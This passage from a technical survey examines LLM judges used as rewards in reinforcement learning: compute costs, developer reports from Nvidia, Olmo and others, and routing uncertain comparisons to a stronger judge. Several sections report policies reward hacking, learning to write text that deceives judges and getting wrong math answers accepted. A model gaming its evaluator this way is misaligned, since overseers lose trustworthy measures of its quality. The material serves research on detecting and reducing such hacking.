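With eight rollouts, pairwise judging needs 3.5 times as many judgements as judging each rollout separately, or 7 times as many if each pair is judged in both orders. The sixfold slowdown lies between these figures. Doubling the number of rollouts roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so a pairwise method that seems practical with the four rollouts of Xu and colleagues can require a great deal of compute with the 16 that many developers use.

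*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report from Nvidia, describes a way to reduce the number of judgements. The judge, a trained version of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, reasons about two responses before scoring them. With 16 rollouts per prompt, comparing all pairs would take 120 judgements, and the report calls this approach "prohibitively expensive" for large groups. Nvidia instead arranged the rollouts in a circle, and the judge compared each one with the next, and the last with the first. This takes 16 judgements, and each rollout appears once first and once second, which reduces the effect of order.

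With 128 prompts per batch, the circle needs 2,048 comparisons per update instead of 15,360. However, each response meets only two others, so a mediocre response between two bad ones could look good. Nvidia's judge avoids some of this problem by giving each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 as well as ranking the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). A response's reward is its average score over its two comparisons. If two responses get the same score, the ranking separates them:

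first score = s + (3.5 − ranking), second score = s + (ranking − 3.5).

If both responses score 4 and the ranking is 2, their adjusted scores are 5.5 and 2.5. The helpfulness scores are supposed to mean the same thing in every comparison, so a weak response gains less from being compared with other weak responses than it would if the judge only picked winners.

Another way to use fewer judgements is to compare every rollout with the same response. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes how Shopee, an e-commerce company, trained a reasoning model with hundreds of billions of parameters using a judge with eight billion. Where a reference answer is available, the judge compares each response with it and gives 1 point if the response is at least as good and 0 if it is worse.

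Comparing every rollout with the same reference answer makes the results comparable, and that answer has to be written only once. But the reference needs to be about as good as the policy's own answers. If every rollout beats it, or every one loses to it, the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Comparing rollouts with one another avoids this, because some normally beat others however good the policy becomes.

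The number of comparisons is a choice about how to spend money. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), also from Nvidia, uses a judge based on the same 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 but compares every pair of rollouts, the kind of comparison another Nvidia team had called prohibitively expensive. The stated reason is better training signals.

### Impossible or expensive

Xu and colleagues call the direct use of reasoning judges in online RLHF intractable. Elsewhere in the paper they say only that evaluating every response is unrealistic "given the limited computational budget", and in their slides they say that the cost of inference might block the training loop. In an appendix they attribute their cap of 200 requests per minute to their budget and the early date of their experiments, and note that other strong models may now have higher limits. At 2,000 requests per minute, their 117,000 comparisons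 would take just under an hour, if the provider could handle that rate.

The word is too strong if it means impossible, because Liu, Yu and colleagues and the Nvidia teams have all trained policies with reasoning judges in the loop. It makes more sense as a claim about cost, and the cost relative to the rest of training varies widely.

The judge's share of the training compute depends heavily on the length of the rollouts. When the policy writes a short answer, a long judgement can easily take more compute than the answer did. A policy that reasons for thousands of tokens before it answers already uses a lot of compute, and the judge may not have to read that reasoning. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*'s training, for example, the judge received only the final answer.

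We can estimate roughly how much this matters for an eight-billion-parameter policy and the judge with 37 billion active parameters from the first table. Writing a rollout takes 2 operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes about 6, because training also includes a backward pass through the network. The judge reads 1,500 tokens, made up of the prompt and two final answers, and writes 1,000. The table divides the operations for judging by those for writing the rollouts and learning from them.

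| Length of each rollout | One comparison per rollout | All pairs of 4 rollouts | All pairs of 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens, all of them the answer | 5.8 | 8.7 | 43 |
| 10,000 tokens, including a 500-token answer | 0.29 | 0.43 | 2.2 |

With short rollouts, the judge uses several times as much computation as everything else in the loop. With long rollouts and one comparison each, it adds 29%. A larger policy would lower all the figures. The calculation ignores that generating text is less efficient than training, so it gives only the order of magnitude. Still, it explains how one team can consider a judge too computationally demanding to use while another treats it as a moderate addition. Xu and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter policy that wrote at most 1,024 tokens, which is close to the worst case for a judge as large as R1.

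### Overlapping the work

More computation need not mean a longer wait. In the simplest version of the loop, each stage waits for the one before, so the delays add up:

time per update = writing + judging + learning.

If separate GPUs do these jobs at the same time, the slowest job largely determines the pace:

time per update ≈ the longest of writing, judging and learning.

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives figures for such a loop. The policies generated more than 10,000 tokens per rollout on average, with a maximum of about 32,000. In one representative run, each update took about 1,000 seconds, but learning took only 125. Generation and learning overlapped, so generation, the slower step, determined how long each update took. The 32-billion-parameter policy used 20 servers for generation and 8 for learning. A judge that finished within the 1,000 seconds would hardly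 have slowed such a run.

The unequal length of rollouts also helps, because a judge can start on the short ones while the policy is still generating the long ones. If the judge generates tokens as fast as the policy, a 1,000-token judgement of the last rollout adds about 3% to the time that a 32,000-token rollout takes. The judge can start early only if the program sends it each response as soon as it is complete, instead of waiting for the whole batch.

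*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an Nvidia training program that collects finished rollouts in a buffer and updates the policy whenever it has enough of them, while other GPUs continue to generate rollouts. Those GPUs can receive new weights in the middle of a rollout, so a single response may contain text from two versions of the policy. The judge models run on the same cluster as the rest of the system. A slow verdict doesn't leave the training GPUs idle as long as enough other rollouts are ready.

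The drawback is that the policy learns from responses that an older version of itself wrote, and updates become less reliable as the gap between versions grows. Nvidia therefore kept the GPUs that generate responses at most one version behind and excluded tokens whose probabilities had changed too much. A slow judge either makes the responses older by the time the policy learns from them or forces the developer to add GPUs for judging. Overlap can hide a delay, but the judge still needs the same computation, and the developer still has to pay for its GPUs.

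Better engineering can also reduce the total time and computation that training takes. The Olmo team first trained its seven-billion-parameter reasoning model in about 15 days, then repeated the run in 6 days on newer infrastructure, with similar results. One improvement was to start a new rollout as soon as an old one finished. Without this, the team estimates that up to 54% of the computation for generating rollouts would have been wasted at the maximum rollout length it used. The same technique works for judges, whose reasoning also varies in length.

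A smaller judge may be the cheapest improvement. On the hard subset of RM-Bench, Qwen3-8B came within 4.5 points of R1, and by the rule of thumb it needs about a fifth as many operations for a judgement of the same length. It also fits on a single GPU. A developer who needs R1's accuracy still has to use R1 or a similar model, but the cost of a given accuracy has fallen with each generation of models.

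### What developers report

Six technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe judges inside the training loop. The table covers the judges that assess the overall quality of a response.

| Report | Judge | Reasoning | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters, used as it comes | Off | One score per rollout |
| *Each Prompt Matters* | Eight billion parameters, trained on preferences | On | One comparison with a reference, where available |
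| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Qwen3, 235 billion parameters, trained on preferences | On | Circle of rollouts |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Same starting model, trained to apply stated principles | On | Pairwise |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Same starting model, trained on preferences | On | All pairs |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super* | Newer judge, trained to reason more briefly | On | One comparison with a fixed response |

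Four of the six reports come from Nvidia, which has more reason than most developers to use GPU time freely, so they are better evidence of what is feasible than of what is usual. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes its method as similar to the one in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, except that the judge is used throughout the main stage of reinforcement learning as well as in a separate final stage.

The most recent report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes several ways Nvidia reduced the compute used for judging. For the stage that teaches conversation and human preferences, Nvidia retrained an earlier judge with a penalty for long reasoning. It also had the judge compare each rollout with one fixed response from Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, instead of with other rollouts. The reward is the average of the judge's scores on separate criteria, so two rollouts that both beat Gemma's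 response can still earn different rewards.

The judge also uses multi-token prediction, which reduces the number of passes it needs. A small addition to the model drafts several tokens, and the full model checks the draft in one pass, much as it would read existing text. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, with drafts of seven tokens, the average accepted length was 4.6 tokens. A judge with the same average would need about 220 passes for 1,000 tokens. Nvidia reports that shorter reasoning and multi-token prediction together made training substantially faster, but gives no separate figure for either.

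Nvidia used the judge to train a specialised teacher model, but not in the last stage of training, where the final model learned from this teacher and several others. In that stage, the final model writes a response, and the teacher computes the probability it would have assigned to each token. This again takes a single parallel pass, with no written verdict. Training raises the probability of tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the final model does, and lowers the probability of the others. The developers therefore spend compute on the judge's reasoning while they train one teacher, and can pass on the result with a method that needs less.

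*Olmo 3* describes the opposite choice for open-ended conversation, where the judge scores each response between 0 and 1 with reasoning switched off and its output limited to 2,048 tokens. Saving computation may not be the main reason. Conversation makes up about a fifth of the prompts for the reasoning models. Reasoning for 1,000 tokens about each of those responses would have added about 2% to the computation for writing 10,000-token rollouts with the 32-billion-parameter policy, and about 9% with the seven-billion-parameter one. A judge without reasoning is also simpler to run and less likely to hit its output limit before giving a verdict.

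Developers also use judges for the narrower task of checking an answer, where the judge has less need to reason because it is given the correct answer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* lists a version of Qwen3 that does not produce a long chain of reasoning as the judge for questions about long documents, although Nvidia used the reasoning version to train its judge of overall quality. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge that verifies mathematics and science answers, at 4,096 responses per update, nearly all of them in science.

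None of the reasoning judges in the table is zero-shot. Nvidia and Shopee trained theirs on preference data, and the only judge of overall quality used without such training had its reasoning switched off. These reports are good evidence that reasoning judges are practical in a training loop, but not that developers rely on the untrained kind that Xu and colleagues recommend.

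## Experiments that train a model on a judge's verdicts

A judge that picks the better response in 90% of a benchmark's pairs can still be a poor guide in training if the policy learns to write the kind of responses the judge gets wrong. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether reasoning judges keep their advantage when a policy is trained on their verdicts, using open-ended prompts where no program can check the answer.

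### One standard for judges and policies

The design follows Gao and colleagues' experiment with reward models. The gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort, scored responses from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to judge from about 164,000 examples.

Unlike the non-reasoning judges, the reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, a step known as *distillation*. They then had a round of reinforcement learning with

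reward = 1 − (predicted score − correct score)² / 81,

or −1 if the output contained no valid score. A prediction one point off earns 0.99, and a prediction three points off earns 0.89. This second step mainly taught the judges to finish properly. It cut the share of malformed outputs from between 5 and 10% to under 1%.

The team then trained three policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 updates on prompts that the judges had not seen. The reward for a rollout was the judge's expected score, so a judge that put 70% probability on a score of 8 and 30% on a score of 9 would give a reward of 8.3. At intervals, both the judge used in training and gpt-oss-120b scored the policy's responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

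### Which judges led to high scores

Non-reasoning judges of every size led to severe reward hacking. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold-standard score peaked and then dropped. Larger judges generally allowed a higher peak and delayed the drop, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, tested at four strengths with the Llama policy, did not prevent it either.

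Policies trained on the distilled reasoning judges of four and eight billion parameters also received nearly the maximum score from their own judge, but this time the gold-standard score rose as well. It rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then much faster. A distilled judge with 1.7 billion parameters did less well. Its policies peaked higher than those trained on the non-reasoning judge of the same size, but then declined.

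The team also varied the judges to find out what caused the difference. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, measured on a fixed test set.

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' gold-standard score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | High |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
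| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled at medium effort | 86.0 | Lower on average than at high effort |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | High |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled at low effort | 79.9 | More severe hacking than at medium effort |

A judge's agreement with the gold standard on the test set hardly predicts what happens in training. The judge that used rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b for each prompt had the highest agreement but still failed. The distilled 4B judge led to high scores, although its agreement was almost 4 points lower. The 8B judge trained only with reinforcement learning had nearly the same agreement as the 4B judge, but the policies trained on its verdicts hacked their reward.

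Reasoning before the verdict was therefore not enough, because the judges trained only with reinforcement learning also reasoned. They had to work out for themselves how to reach the right scores. A judge can match the gold standard's scores on ordinary responses for reasons that no longer hold once the responses change. A judge that has learned the gold standard's way of reasoning is more likely to agree with it on unfamiliar text, including when the gold standard is wrong. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not test it directly.

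The team also trained policies using rewards from Qwen3-4B with reasoning on and no fine-tuning. It was the only zero-shot judge used to supply rewards. The policies' rewards from this judge rose quickly, but the policies improved very little by the gold standard. Distillation therefore accounts for most of the apparent success of the distilled 4B judge. Results from a judge of that size give little evidence of how DeepSeek-R1 would do if it supplied the rewards.

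### What the high scores measured

The responses show, however, that instead of doing what the user asked, the Llama policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge had learned to write text that deceives a judge into giving a high score. Liu, Yu and colleagues found this strategy in all of the about 100 responses they read. Their prompt already told the judge to look for such attempts and rate them very poorly. They then rewrote the prompt to target this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

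GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the Llama policy's training, did no better at judging the policy's responses. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, it saw different prompts from those used in training and compared each response with one from a fixed baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 89.2% and not far below the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3. A 70-billion-parameter model that Nvidia built on Llama 3.1 scored 36.4%.

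Training on a pairwise judge made the deception more effective. The Llama policy trained on an 8B reasoning judge that compared rollouts with one another scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on Arena-Hard's technical prompts. The policy trained on the pointwise judge scored only 39.1% on the technical prompts. The policies based on Qwen models did not reach the same level, so the outcome also depends on the policy.

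Both kinds of judge had weaknesses that a policy could exploit. The gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, mostly did not share those of the non-reasoning judges, so its scores fell and revealed the problem. The distilled judges seem to have inherited weaknesses from gpt-oss-120b along with its reasoning, so responses that earned undeserved high scores from them also earned high scores from it. By the gold standard, these policies did not hack their reward at all, but their responses would be worthless to a user. A developer may even be worse off with the reasoning judge, because scores from a stronger judge monitoring the run would rise steadily.

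This matters for zero-shot judges because gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 were both used zero-shot here. A judge that generalised well would correctly assess even text written to deceive a judge, which is very unlike ordinary responses. Benchmark accuracy doesn't measure this weakness, because benchmark responses come from models that were not trained against a judge. A strong judge's approval is therefore poor evidence that a policy has improved if the policy was trained on a similar judge, and the final measure has to come from people or checkable answers.

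Liu, Yu and colleagues did not train a policy on gpt-oss-120b's verdicts. But if an 8B policy could find that model's weaknesses by training on a much smaller judge's verdicts, it could probably find them at least as easily by training on those of the large one.

The length of training probably matters too. The steep rise after 700 to 1,000 updates suggests that the policies learned the strategy then, and the slower gains before it may include some real improvement. The training run by Xu, Lu and colleagues lasted 76 updates, so it may have ended long before a similar strategy could develop. However, a short run is not necessarily safe. Liu, Yu and colleagues added the warnings to their prompt because policies in preliminary experiments already tended to write such text.

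### Judges of grade-school mathematics

An experiment doesn't need a gold-standard judge if its problems have known answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Wang tested 12 pairings of these policies with eight zero-shot judges, which had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

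The judge received the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer. It answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution's final answer was correct, without reasoning first. The reward was an adjusted version of the probability it gave to "yes".

Wang measured how well each judge could separate right from wrong solutions before training began. The measure, called AUC, is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen correct solution a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing. The *fooled fraction* shows how much worse the judge then became:

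fooled fraction = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

where F₀ is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted at the start and F is the share it accepted late in training. The Qwen2.5-7B judge, for example, accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong solutions at first and 47% later, which gives about 0.37. The table shows the results for this policy, which solved 33% of the held-out problems before training.

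| Judge | AUC at the start | Accepted at the start (%) | Accepted after 150 updates (%) | Correct after 150 updates (%) | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47 | 58 | 33 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57 | 91 | 25 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60 | 88 | 30 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 59 | 94 | 21 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 60 | 91 | 11 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 62 | 100 | 2 | 0.99 |
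| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68 | 100 | 9 | 0.98 |

Every judge accepted more of the policy's answers after training, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat or fell. With the weakest judges, the policy lost most of its original ability. The larger policy's accuracy started at 61% and ended between 43% and 61%. Across all 12 pairings, the largest average gain at any point in training was 3.7 points, about one standard error on a test of 200 problems.

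These policies could get wrong solutions accepted without including text aimed at the judge. The solutions were fluent and looked like ordinary ones. The 7B Qwen judge accepted one in which every step was correct until the last, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

Policies tended to fool better judges less. The rank correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69 over the 12 pairings, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each model family, the larger judge was also fooled less. Accuracy before training is therefore somewhat predictive, but imprecise. The three judges with an AUC between 0.829 and 0.844 ended with fooled fractions from 0.67 to 0.85.

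Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers instead of a judge, to check whether accuracy had stayed flat because the recipe was too weak to teach these policies anything. The larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so the judges were the reason it had not improved before. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. It might not have improved in 150 updates under any reward, but rewarding correct answers did not make it collapse as the weaker judges did.

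The training logs were a misleading measure of learning. The share of correct rollouts rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, by 15 percentage points or more in some. In the four cases that Wang checked, this was mostly because the policy gave its most common answer more consistently, although that answer was correct no more often than before.

The experiment is small, with one type of problem, two to four runs per pairing and policies far smaller than a useful assistant. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, ran the computations and wrote the paper under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the results. The main limitation is that none of the judges reasoned. A judge would probably catch the error in the sum of 5, 8 and 28 if it did the calculation, so a reasoning judge might well have done better.

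### Does a stronger judge solve the problem?

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw similar behaviour in much stronger models. On mathematics tasks, a policy about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash quickly learned to exploit its judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They argue that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, as it would be if developers used current judges to train future models.

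Wang tried to find out whether this gap in ability or the judge's quality matters more. The gap in the judge's favour is larger between the 0.5B policy and the 3B Qwen judge than between the 1.5B policy and the 7B judge. If the gap mattered more, the 3B judge should have resisted longer, but its policy fooled it about three and a half times sooner. A second such comparison gave the same result. However, 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and only one judge was smaller than its policy.

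*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) also used GSM8K, but trained Qwen3 policies on their own verdicts, with their reasoning suppressed. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families and judges with up to 14 billion parameters also accepted wrong answers from these policies. Even when three judges from different families all had to approve an answer, 55% of these wrong answers passed. Larger judges can therefore be harder to fool, as Wang found, but still be unreliable.

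Zhou traces the problem to the judge seeing the proposed answer. A judge shown a plausible solution tends to assess whether it is plausible. Telling the judge to recompute the answer did not solve this, but having it commit to its own answer first did. With this method as the reward, the false acceptance rate stayed at zero throughout training.

That remedy resembles what trained reasoning judges such as J1 partly learned to do, which was to write a reference answer before comparing the responses. It works only if the judge can solve the problem, and it does not obviously extend to essays or advice. The size of the gap between pass rate and accuracy also depends on the policy. Because the pass rate cannot exceed 100%, the gap can be at most 100% minus the accuracy. A policy that is right 20% of the time can therefore have a gap of up to 80 points (Zhou's had reached 74), while the limit is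 5 points for a policy that is right 95% of the time.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues kept the same weak judge but added a critic, a second model that argues against the policy's solution before the judge decides. This kept the judge's performance up throughout training, and the policy's accuracy peaked higher than without the critic. But the critic also trains on the judge's decisions, so it too may learn to deceive the judge unless the developers constrain it.

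### Real gains from a reasoning judge

Training on a reasoning judge's verdicts can improve a policy, as measured by a standard that doesn't depend on another judge. Guo and colleagues used their 32-billion-parameter judge, RRM, to train a seven-billion-parameter policy that could already reason. The training questions covered many subjects, and neither model saw the correct answers.

For each question the policy wrote eight responses, and each was compared with four randomly chosen others. The program converted the 32 results into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess, and used these as rewards. A response gains more from beating a highly rated opponent than a weak one, which partly corrects for being assigned weak opponents. Eight responses form only 28 distinct pairs, so this scheme used slightly more judgements than comparing every pair once.

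The policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA improved steadily during training. Both benchmarks have known answers, so the policy could not have raised its scores by deceiving an evaluator. This is the best evidence here that training on a reasoning judge's verdicts can produce real progress without an answer key. However, it comes from one policy tested on questions that have correct answers, and Guo and colleagues report no run with a scalar reward model in place of the judge.

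In a DPO experiment, three judges labelled pairs of responses to the same 80,000 prompts, and a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B was trained on each judge's labels.

| Source of labels | Score on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| No further training | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 51.9 |
| RRM 7B | 53.8 |
| RRM 32B | 55.4 |

All three sets of labels helped a lot, and the choice between them mattered much less. The scores from GPT-4o's labels and the larger RRM's labels differ by 3.5 points, barely more than the margin of error of 2 to 3 points on each. Trained reasoning judges often led models like GPT-4o by much more on the benchmarks in earlier sections. Labelling a fixed set of responses is also a weak test of a judge, because the policy cannot submit new responses for it to assess. Arena-Hard relies on a language model's verdicts, and a deceptive policy scored 89.6% on the same kind of test, so the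 Arena-Hard scores are weaker evidence than the results on MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

### A verifier that knows the answer

The judge's task is much easier if it is given the correct answer. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide whether a policy's short final answer means the same as the reference answer. This small model reasons in writing and then gives a verdict of true or false. The researchers considered a large model such as Gemini 2.0 too expensive to use as the judge in large-scale training, so they trained the small model on examples labelled by Gemini.

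The alternative was a program that compares answers by fixed rules and can therefore miss a correct answer written in a different form. In one example, the reference answer was 4.9 J and the policy wrote 4.9 N·m, which is the same quantity. The program rejected it, but the small model accepted it.

Ma and colleagues tested two verifiers, a small model and a rule-based program, on 50,000 answers that Gemini had marked correct. The small model accepted 78.7% of them and the rule-based program 22.2%. They then trained Qwen3-4B on each verifier's verdicts for 120 updates.

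| Test | Model as verifier | Rules as verifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 60.1 | 58.1 | +2.0 |
| GPQA | 39.4 | 37.9 | +1.5 |
| SuperGPQA | 30.5 | 30.1 | +0.4 |
| Mathematics | 50.4 | 50.0 | +0.4 |

A difference of more than 56 points in agreement led to a gain of at most 2 points in the trained policy. Part of the reason is that the agreement test contained only answers that Gemini accepted, so a verifier that accepted every answer would have scored 100%. Wrongly rejecting correct answers also does limited harm, because the policy can still learn from the correct ones that the verifier accepts. The rule-based run plateaued on MMLU-Pro after about 60 updates, while the other was still improving at the end, so longer training might have widened the gap.

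Wrongly accepting bad answers is more dangerous, since the policy then learns to produce more of them. This verifier's design limits the risk. It receives only the final answer, so a persuasive argument cannot influence it, and the policy loses up to half a point of reward if that answer is much longer or shorter than the reference. A judge of open-ended writing has to read the whole response and has no reference to compare it with.

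Accuracy does not guarantee that a verifier is safe to train on. Wang cites an experiment by Huang, Zeng and colleagues in which policies exploited model-based verifiers of mathematics that were more accurate on fixed tests, particularly fine-tuned ones. But Wang also cites work in which scores on a mathematical reward benchmark tracked how well a scorer picked good responses from a larger set.

### How a scalar reward model would compare

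None of these experiments compares a strong zero-shot judge with a scalar reward model as the reward in training, let alone with equal compute. In the closest direct comparison, which did not involve training, Guo and colleagues had several scorers pick the best of 32 responses to each question and measured how often the chosen response was correct.

| Scorer | Average | MATH | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
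| Skywork-Reward, 27B (scalar reward model) | 55.8 | 56.3 | 67.0 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 56.0 | 56.9 | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| RRM 7B | 66.8 | 82.0 | 69.1 | 49.2 |
| RRM 32B | 77.4 | 89.8 | 81.3 | 61.1 |

Picking the best of many responses is a somewhat demanding test of a scorer, because one bad response with an undeserved high score is enough to spoil the result. The scalar reward model and the zero-shot judge did equally well, and both trained reasoning judges did better. But the zero-shot judge, GPT-4o, is not a reasoning model, and the reward model dates from 2024. The RRMs had also trained on many problems with checkable answers.

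The advantage is much smaller against a scorer that specialises in mathematics. In a second test on MATH with eight responses per problem, the 32B RRM reached 90.4%, compared with 88.5% for a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained to score the steps of mathematical solutions. A majority vote among the eight answers, which needs no scorer, reached 86.8%, and a perfect scorer would have reached 91.7%.

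The RRM also used far more compute than the scalar reward model. To find the best of 32 responses, it ran a knockout tournament of 31 comparisons and reasoned about each one, while the scalar reward model read each response once.

In the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the 14B non-reasoning judge needs roughly as much compute per verdict as the 8B reasoning judge. The non-reasoning judges read a response and produce an expected score in one step, much as a scalar reward model does. For a prompt and response totalling 1,000 tokens, the 14B judge needs 28 trillion operations, by the rule of thumb of 2 operations per parameter per token. The 8B reasoning judge also writes about 980 tokens, so it needs 32 trillion. A 4B reasoning judge would need only 16 trillion if it wrote as much, yet training with it led to far higher gold-standard scores than training with the 14B non-reasoning judge.

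For the same number of operations, then, reasoning raised those scores more than size did, although the reasoning judges had also been trained by distillation and took much longer to reach each verdict. But the scores depended on deception, so the comparison does not show that training on the reasoning judge produced a better policy. It also did not include a strong zero-shot judge. A convincing test would train copies of one policy on R1 or a newer judge and on a well-trained reward model such as Skywork-Reward-V2, with the same total compute, and have people assess the results. The training would also have to run long enough that the policies could find each scorer's weaknesses.

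## Sending only uncertain comparisons to the judge

A developer can save compute by using a strong judge for only some comparisons. Xu and colleagues let a pairwise reward model score most pairs of rollouts and sent the rest to DeepSeek-R1. Choosing the judge case by case is called *routing*. Their procedure has four steps for each pair.

1. The reward model reads the prompt and both responses and outputs two numbers. The preference g is positive if the first response seems better. The uncertainty u grows as the comparison becomes less like those in the training data.
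2. The program repeats this with the responses swapped and averages the results, which reduces the effect of order.
3. If u is at or below a chosen threshold, the program uses g / u as the difference between the two scores. A less familiar comparison therefore counts for less.
4. If u is above the threshold, R1 compares the responses. Its verdict counts as a difference of +2 or −2, or 0 for a tie.

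A difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%, so R1's verdict carries a lot of weight but does not count as certain.

### Distance from the training data

A reward model can be uncertain for two reasons, which Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, treat separately. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the preferences themselves, because people disagree and change their minds. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Xu and colleagues route only by epistemic uncertainty, since a stronger judge can't settle a question of taste. They calculate it as

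u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ).

- φ is a list of 4,096 numbers that describes the comparison. The program computes it from the model's final internal representation of the text, using fixed random weights and a cosine. A learned weighted sum of the same numbers gives g.
- Σ is a square table of 4,096 rows and columns, computed from the training set once training is over. It records which kinds of comparison the training set covers poorly.
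- φᵀΣφ combines the two into one number, which is small if the training set contains many comparisons with similar features.
- λ sets how strongly unfamiliarity counts. Xu and colleagues used 10.

The table Σ is the inverse of

τI + the sum, over all training comparisons, of q(1 − q)φφᵀ,

where q is the probability that the model gives to the first response being better, I is the identity matrix and τ is 0.001. Each training comparison adds to the sum and so lowers the uncertainty of similar ones.

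As a simplified case, suppose that n training comparisons have exactly the same features as the new one, the others have nothing in common with it, and q is 0.5 for each of the n. The list φ has a length of about 1, so φᵀΣφ is 1 / (0.001 + 0.25n). With no matching comparisons, u is 100. It falls to 2.2 with ten matches and to 1.3 with about 60. Xu and colleagues set thresholds between 1.20 and 1.45, which correspond here to 91 matches at the low end and 36 at the high end. Real comparisons overlap only partly, so these numbers are just a guide to what the thresholds mean.

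The method works only if the model's internal representation separates unfamiliar text from familiar text. Xu and colleagues encourage this with spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances, but they apply it only in the last block of the network. Even so, the reward model's accuracy fell as u rose on both RewardBench and RM-Bench, and average uncertainty was higher on these benchmarks than on held-out pairs from the reward model's own data set.

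Calculating u takes tens of millions of operations, compared with trillions for reading the text. The change to the model lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on each benchmark and on the held-out pairs.

### Why the reward model compares pairs

Xu and colleagues use a pairwise reward model because a pointwise model's scores have an arbitrary baseline, which makes its uncertainty hard to measure. Suppose one pointwise model gives two responses scores of 5 and 3, and another gives them −2 and −4. The models differ by 7 points on each response but make the same prediction about which response people will prefer. Treating the 7-point gap as a sign of uncertainty would wrongly make both scores look highly uncertain. A pairwise model directly outputs the difference between the two responses' scores, which is 2 in both cases.

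The problem disappears if the training data contain ratings of individual responses. Lou and colleagues trained their models on such ratings, which cover qualities like helpfulness and coherence. Each model outputs an average and a spread for every quality, and the spread represents aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they trained three models from different random starting points and measured the largest gap between their scores. Their method needs ratings, which are scarcer than preferences, and it runs three models on each response, whereas Xu and colleagues' method needs only one.

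The two teams also use uncertainty differently. Lou and colleagues discard or penalise highly uncertain rewards, and report that policies trained on the remaining rewards improved more than policies trained on all of them. Discarding a reward avoids a possible mistake, but the policy then learns nothing from that response. Xu and colleagues instead send uncertain comparisons to the judge.

### From differences to advantages

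Suppose a policy writes four responses to one prompt, and the threshold is 1.30. Response D is polished but wrong, and it differs from most of the reward model's training data. The numbers below are invented.

| Pair | g | u | g / u | R1's verdict | Difference used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.8 | – | 0.8 |
| A against C | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.2 | – | 1.2 |
| B against C | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 |
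| A against D | −0.70 | 1.40 | −0.5 | A is better | 2 |
| B against D | −1.40 | 1.40 | −1.0 | B is better | 2 |
| C against D | −1.75 | 1.25 | −1.4 | – | −1.4 |

A's advantage, its average difference from the other three, is (0.8 + 1.2 + 2) / 3, or 1.33.

| Response | Advantage, reward model only | Advantage, with routing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| B | −0.47 | 0.53 |
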